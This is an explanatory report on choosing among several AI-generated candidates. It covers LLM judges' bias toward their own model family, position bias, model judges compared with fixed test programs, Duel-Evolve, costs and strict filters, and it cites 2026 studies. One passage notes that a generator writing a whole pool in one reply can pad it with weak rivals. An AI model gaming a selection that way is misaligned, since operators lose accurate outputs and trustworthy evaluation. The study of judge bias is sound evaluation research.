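Each of the four judges favored answers from its own model family. Qwen's answers won 62.0% of their comparisons with the Qwen judge, counting a tie as half a win, and 54.4% with the other three judges. Yi's answers won 49.7% with the Yi judge and 42.1% with the other three. Both judges therefore raised their own family's result by 7.6 percentage points, but Qwen's answers were better, so the win rates from each family's own judge alone make Qwen look biased and Yi look fair. The rise was 8.4 points for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama. Taking human verdicts on the same answers into account did not reduce the effect.

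Familiarity may explain much of the judges' preference for text from their own model family. They assigned about twice as much probability per token to that text as to other text, and allowing for this reduced the measured preference by 61%.

A model that writes all eight candidates and then judges them cannot favour one author over another. It may still favour the candidate with the most predictable wording, which would count against the rare proposal that names the supplier Halden. Favouritism between authors matters more when the candidates come from several models, or when a person wrote one of them.

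Removing the names of whoever wrote each answer is easy, but the evidence on whether it reduces judges' preference for their own answers is mixed. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked the same answer. Revealing who wrote each answer reduced this bias by only about 8%. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a task in which models make selections instead of writing text. Self-preference disappeared when the judges had no information about who had made each selection. Labeling a selection "self" raised its score and labeling it "other" lowered it, regardless of who had made it. The two results are compatible if judges respond to style as well as to names, since a written answer keeps its style when the name is removed.

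### Mistakes that generator and judge share

Some of a judge model's apparent favouritism towards its own answers is confusion. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) examined cases where a judge's own answer was wrong or worse than its rival, replaced that answer with another model's equally poor one, and had the judge vote again. On a reading-comprehension test, a small Qwen model gave its own wrong answers 30.0% of its vote on average, and gave other models' wrong answers 6.5 points more. On general instructions, by contrast, Gemma 2 9B gave its own inferior answers 43.5% of its vote, 22.9 points more than it gave comparable answers from other models, so about half of its apparent self-preference was real.

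When Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier studies with this control, about half of the results lost statistical significance. The size of the remaining effect is unclear because their abstract gives 89.6% as the share of self-preference that the surviving results cover, while their introduction gives it as the share that the judges' uncertainty explains.

In best-of-N selection, a judge model that can't tell which answers are correct can be as harmful as one that favours its own outputs. Judges are least reliable on questions they cannot answer themselves, and if the same model writes the candidates, most of the candidates for those questions will be wrong. A judge from another model family helps to the extent that it can answer questions the generating model cannot.

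Judges also respond to the order of the candidates. In 55.4% of Awuni and colleagues' pairs, the verdict changed when the two answers swapped places. A judge that picked answers at random would change its verdict in half the pairs, so a higher rate means that position was deciding many of them. The judges chose the first answer 77.8% of the time. Wording can affect the verdict too. In Wahi's tests, one agent's scores rose because its new vocabulary suited the judge.

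An operator can ask the model to compare each pair in both orders and count only the verdicts that agree. This doubles the number of calls and discards any real preference on pairs where the verdicts differ. The ten median tests don't need this correction because they run each function separately.

### Tasks that no program scores well

For many kinds of work, nobody has a program that measures quality, and writing one may be as hard as doing the task. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) studies legal reviews of company purchases and contracts, which experts mark against hand-written lists of 58 to 73 criteria per task. One criterion requires a memo's summary to give the total contract value of $43.2 million. A program could search for that figure, but somebody must first work it out from the documents, which is a large part of the review.

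Karkehabadi and colleagues had a model draft the criteria. Its large pool of drafts covered 87.6% of the experts' criteria in four test cases. A fixed formula then ranked the drafts by how closely each resembled its neighbours in the pool, and the top 60 covered only 34.9%. A chooser with access to the experts' list could have covered the same 87.6% with 60 drafts. The formula measured how often an idea recurred in the pool, which is a poor proxy for the idea's importance. These figures are rough, because a model decided which drafts matched which criteria and nobody checked its decisions.

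A model judge can do much better than a proxy of that kind. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 nano write eight patches for each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. The same model chose among them by reading the problem and the patches, without running any code. As a *critic*, it examined each patch alone five times, voting each time on whether the patch would fix the problem. A program removed the patches that got no yes votes. As a *comparator*, the model compared the remaining patches in pairs, in both orders, and the program returned the patch with the most wins.

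A single attempt solved 67.0% of the problems and the selected patch solved 76.4%. A perfect chooser would have reached 79.0%, the share of pools that contained a patch that passed the hidden tests. Comparing with the 67.0% figure slightly overstates the gain from selection, because the average patch in these pools passed 68.4% of the time. Most of the gain came from the comparator, since removing the critic lowered the result only to 75.8%, a difference of three problems.

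The table shows how model judges compared with simple fixed programs in the same study. The SWE-bench rows use the comparator without the critic.

| Task | One candidate | Fixed program | Model judge | Perfect chooser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4 nano patches | 68.4% | 70.0% (patch most like the others) | 75.7% | 79.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Gemma 4 31B patches | 56.0% | 62.6% (patch most like the others) | 61.0% | 74.8% |
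| MATH, harder problems | 48.8% | 58.6% (most common answer) | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| LiveCodeBench | 70.2% | 75.2% (public tests) | 75.2% | 81.0% |
| Blocksworld, planning with blocks | 59.5% | 99.0% (plan checker) | 99.0% | – |
| CommonGen, sentences from given words | 80.5% | 80.5% (most common answer) | 73.0% | – |

The judge was clearly better than the program on the MATH problems, where the program only counted how often each final answer appeared, but it had no advantage where the program tested the requirement itself. The Blocksworld plan checker matched the judge while using 18.1 million tokens in total, compared with the judge's 113.7 million. For formal mathematical proofs, the judge raised success from 19.5% to 25.0%, a gain that could be due to chance. A proof checker would have reached 32.3%, the share of candidate pools that contained a valid proof.

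The model judge made the results worse on CommonGen, where the task is to write a sentence containing certain words. The judge probably chose sentences that read well over sentences that contained all the required words, which a few lines of code could have checked.

Judges can also recover much less of the possible gain. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash chose among three patches per SWE-bench problem, one each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. Its choices scored 78.2%. The three models averaged 76.1%, and a perfect chooser would have scored 84.4%, so the judge recovered about a quarter of the possible gain.

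### Duel-Evolve: one model in every role

In *DUEL-EVOLVE* (February 2026), Karlekar, Zheng and colleagues give the model still more control by having it write candidates, compare them in pairs and write new candidates based on the winners. They call the comparisons "self-preferences", meaning the model's choices between its own candidates, not favouritism towards them.

Each candidate i has an unknown quality θᵢ, and the method assumes that the chance of i beating j is

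$$\Pr(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}$$

A candidate whose quality is 1 higher than another's has a 73% chance of winning a comparison between them. A program finds the qualities that best fit all the results so far, which lets it rank candidates that have never been compared directly. It spends further comparisons on candidates that could still be the best. It then puts some of the strongest candidates, with their estimated qualities, back into the generator's prompt, along with some recent ones. Finally, it returns the candidate with the highest estimate.

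With Gemma 3 4B, a small model, the method answered 94% of 150 multiple-choice mathematics questions correctly, more than 20 points above the best alternative. With a larger Gemma model, it solved 37.4% of 99 LiveCodeBench problems, more than 12 points above the other iterative methods tested. On the LiveCodeBench problems, it also used one to four public tests as feedback.

Most of the gain in mathematics came from the repeated rounds, since best-of-N with the same pairwise judging did about as well as taking the most common answer. The scorer in Duel-Evolve is neither external nor blind, and each round feeds the scorer's verdicts back to the generator. Karlekar and colleagues acknowledge that this amplifies any consistent bias in the judge, such as a preference for confident answers over correct ones. An answer key exposes such a bias on mathematics questions, but a company choosing a supplier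 doesn't have one.

### What eight candidates cost

Sunkaraneni and colleagues estimate the cost of each part of their system. They put eight patches at about $0.90 per problem, or $0.11 each.

| Method | Cost per problem | Problems solved out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| One patch | $0.11 | 342 |
| Eight patches, one vote per pair | $0.97 | 377 |
| Eight patches, three votes per pair | $1.10 | 381 |
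| Eight patches, fifteen votes per pair | $1.85 | 379 |

Going from one patch to eight with three votes per pair costs $496 more over the 500 problems and solves about 39 more of them, or almost $13 per extra solution. Doubling the pool to 16 would cost another $450 for the patches alone and raise the ceiling by one problem.

The extra votes should help in theory. If a judge picks the better patch of a pair with probability ½ + σ, and r votes are independent, the majority is wrong with probability at most

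$$e^{-2r\sigma^2}$$

This shrinks towards zero as r grows, but fifteen votes did no better than three, probably because one model's votes on the same pair are not independent. A misreading in the first vote tends to recur in the others, and if the judge favours the wrong patch, more votes only make the wrong verdict more certain. Better evidence did help. A Qwen judge's success on a fixed pool rose from 67.0% to 69.6% when it could read the surrounding code as well as the patches.

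Replacing the three-vote judge with a program would save at most $0.21 of the $1.10, because most of the money goes to writing the patches. On the MATH problems, by contrast, eight solutions took about 7,000 tokens to write and 331,000 to judge, so a good program would have saved nearly all of the tokens. The number of pairs to compare also grows quickly, from 28 for eight candidates to 4,950 for 100, while a program that scores 100 candidates one at a time needs only 100 runs.

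A program also costs money to write and maintain. Suppose an engineer spends four hours writing tests at $80 an hour. At a saving of $0.21 per problem, the tests pay for themselves after about 1,560 problems if they select outputs as well as the judge does and apply to every problem. The ten median tests apply to only one problem. Maintenance adds to the cost whenever the requirements change or someone finds a mistake.

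The added delay is harder to express as a monetary cost. The generator can write all eight candidates at once, but the program has to wait for the slowest. If a call is equally likely to take any time from 2 to 10 minutes, one call takes 6 minutes on average and the slowest of eight takes about 9. Users also can't start reading until the scoring is finished, whereas a single answer can appear word by word.

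When an AI agent acts on a computer, each complete attempt at a task needs its own copy of the computer, and an agent working on somebody's own machine has only one. Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, avoid the copies by generating several possible actions at each step and carrying out only the one that a second model picks. This improved accuracy by 5–10% on long tasks in a command-line terminal. The selecting models were much stronger than the generators, so their ability to solve the tasks may account for part of the gain. Bhandari and colleagues describe the method as more of a thought experiment than a practical approach because it needs so much computation. Replacing the selector with a fixed program would be hard, since few programs can assess whether one command will help to finish a long task.

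### The price of returning nothing

A strict filter can make a system look more accurate just by making it answer less often. *From Candidate Admission to Task-Level Return* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this trade-off with two models, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and gpt-oss-120b. Each model made four attempts at 64 short Python tasks, and each attempt included at least three tests that the model wrote itself. The filter admitted a program only if it had the required form and its own tests ran without failure. A much larger, independent set of tests then showed which programs were correct.

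Adding up the results gives the following totals, with each of the 512 attempts treated as a task of its own.

| | Correct program returned | Wrong or unusable program returned | Nothing returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 457 | 55 | 0 |
| Filter | 346 | 24 | 142 |

The filter removed 31 wrong programs, more than half of the total, but it also discarded 111 correct ones and found no new ones. About four in five of the programs it rejected were therefore correct. If returning no program does no harm, the filter is worthwhile only when a wrong program does at least 3.6 times as much harm as a correct one does good. The ratio is higher if a person must then write the missing program.

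Some correct programs failed because their tests tried to import the function from a file that did not exist. The prompt had not specified a file name. When Usami and colleagues supplied the missing file, the filter accepted 34 more correct programs and one more incorrect one, all from the Qwen model.

Yet with four attempts per task and a rule that returns the first admitted program, every task had the same result as before, including those that returned nothing. In the first half of the tasks, the newly admitted programs were all for tasks whose admitted programs were already correct. In the second half, 4 of the 24 possible orders of the attempts returned one fewer correct program. Because a filter can admit more good candidates without changing the results, an operator who adjusts one needs to count correct, wrong and missing results per task.

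### Hard checks with a judge or a person

If a single method chooses the output, a fixed program is best when it can test nearly everything that matters, as with proofs, block-stacking plans and required words. A model judge alone suits work where few requirements can be tested and mistakes do little harm, such as choosing a title for a newsletter. Much other work falls between these cases, and an operator can combine methods for it.

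One combination uses a program to remove every candidate that breaks a firm requirement, then has a separate model choose among the rest. Even if the model judges badly, it cannot choose a patch that fails the tests or a supplier that misses the delivery date. This suits software changes, because tests can establish what the code does but not whether a maintainer would want it. In *R2E-Gym*, a learned scorer and tests did better together than either did alone, though the learned scorer was applied before the tests.

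The hard checks determine how much the judge can contribute. If all ten median tests are hard checks, only version D survives and the judge has nothing to choose between. If the empty-list test is not a hard check, B survives too. A judge that detects D reordering the caller's list may then pick B, which crashes on an empty list. The programmer wants neither version, so letting the judge reject every survivor and give its reason would be more useful. The programmer could then add an eleventh test and sample a new pool.

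The judge's accuracy also depends on how it marks candidates. On GSM-Plus, a set of school mathematics problems, a critic that marked eight solutions separately gave several the top mark in 92.6% of cases, and its choice was right 62.8% of the time. Comparing pairs raised its accuracy to 75.5%. But pairwise judging is safer when the candidates come from separate calls, because a generator that writes the whole pool in one reply can pad it with weak rivals. The program should also shuffle the candidates and remove any names.

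For a rare and expensive decision, a person can choose from a frozen shortlist. In the supplier example, the program could remove the proposals that miss the deadline or exceed the budget, then pass the three cheapest to a buyer. If each takes 15 minutes to read, the buyer spends 45 minutes instead of the two hours needed for all eight. That is reasonable for a yearly contract but not for thousands of small orders. The buyer can also weigh things the program doesn't check, such as a supplier's conduct in an earlier dispute, and can answer for the decision.

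People also score inconsistently. The two annotators whose labels Awuni and colleagues used agreed on only 66.5% of 400 comparisons. Whoever writes the rules for a shortlist also influences the choice, since a limit of three excludes the fourth-cheapest supplier even if it is far more reliable. The buyer should therefore be able to read all eight proposals, see why each excluded one was left out, and reject all three on the shortlist. If the buyer prefers an excluded proposal, the company can correct the rule and run the selection again with new candidates.
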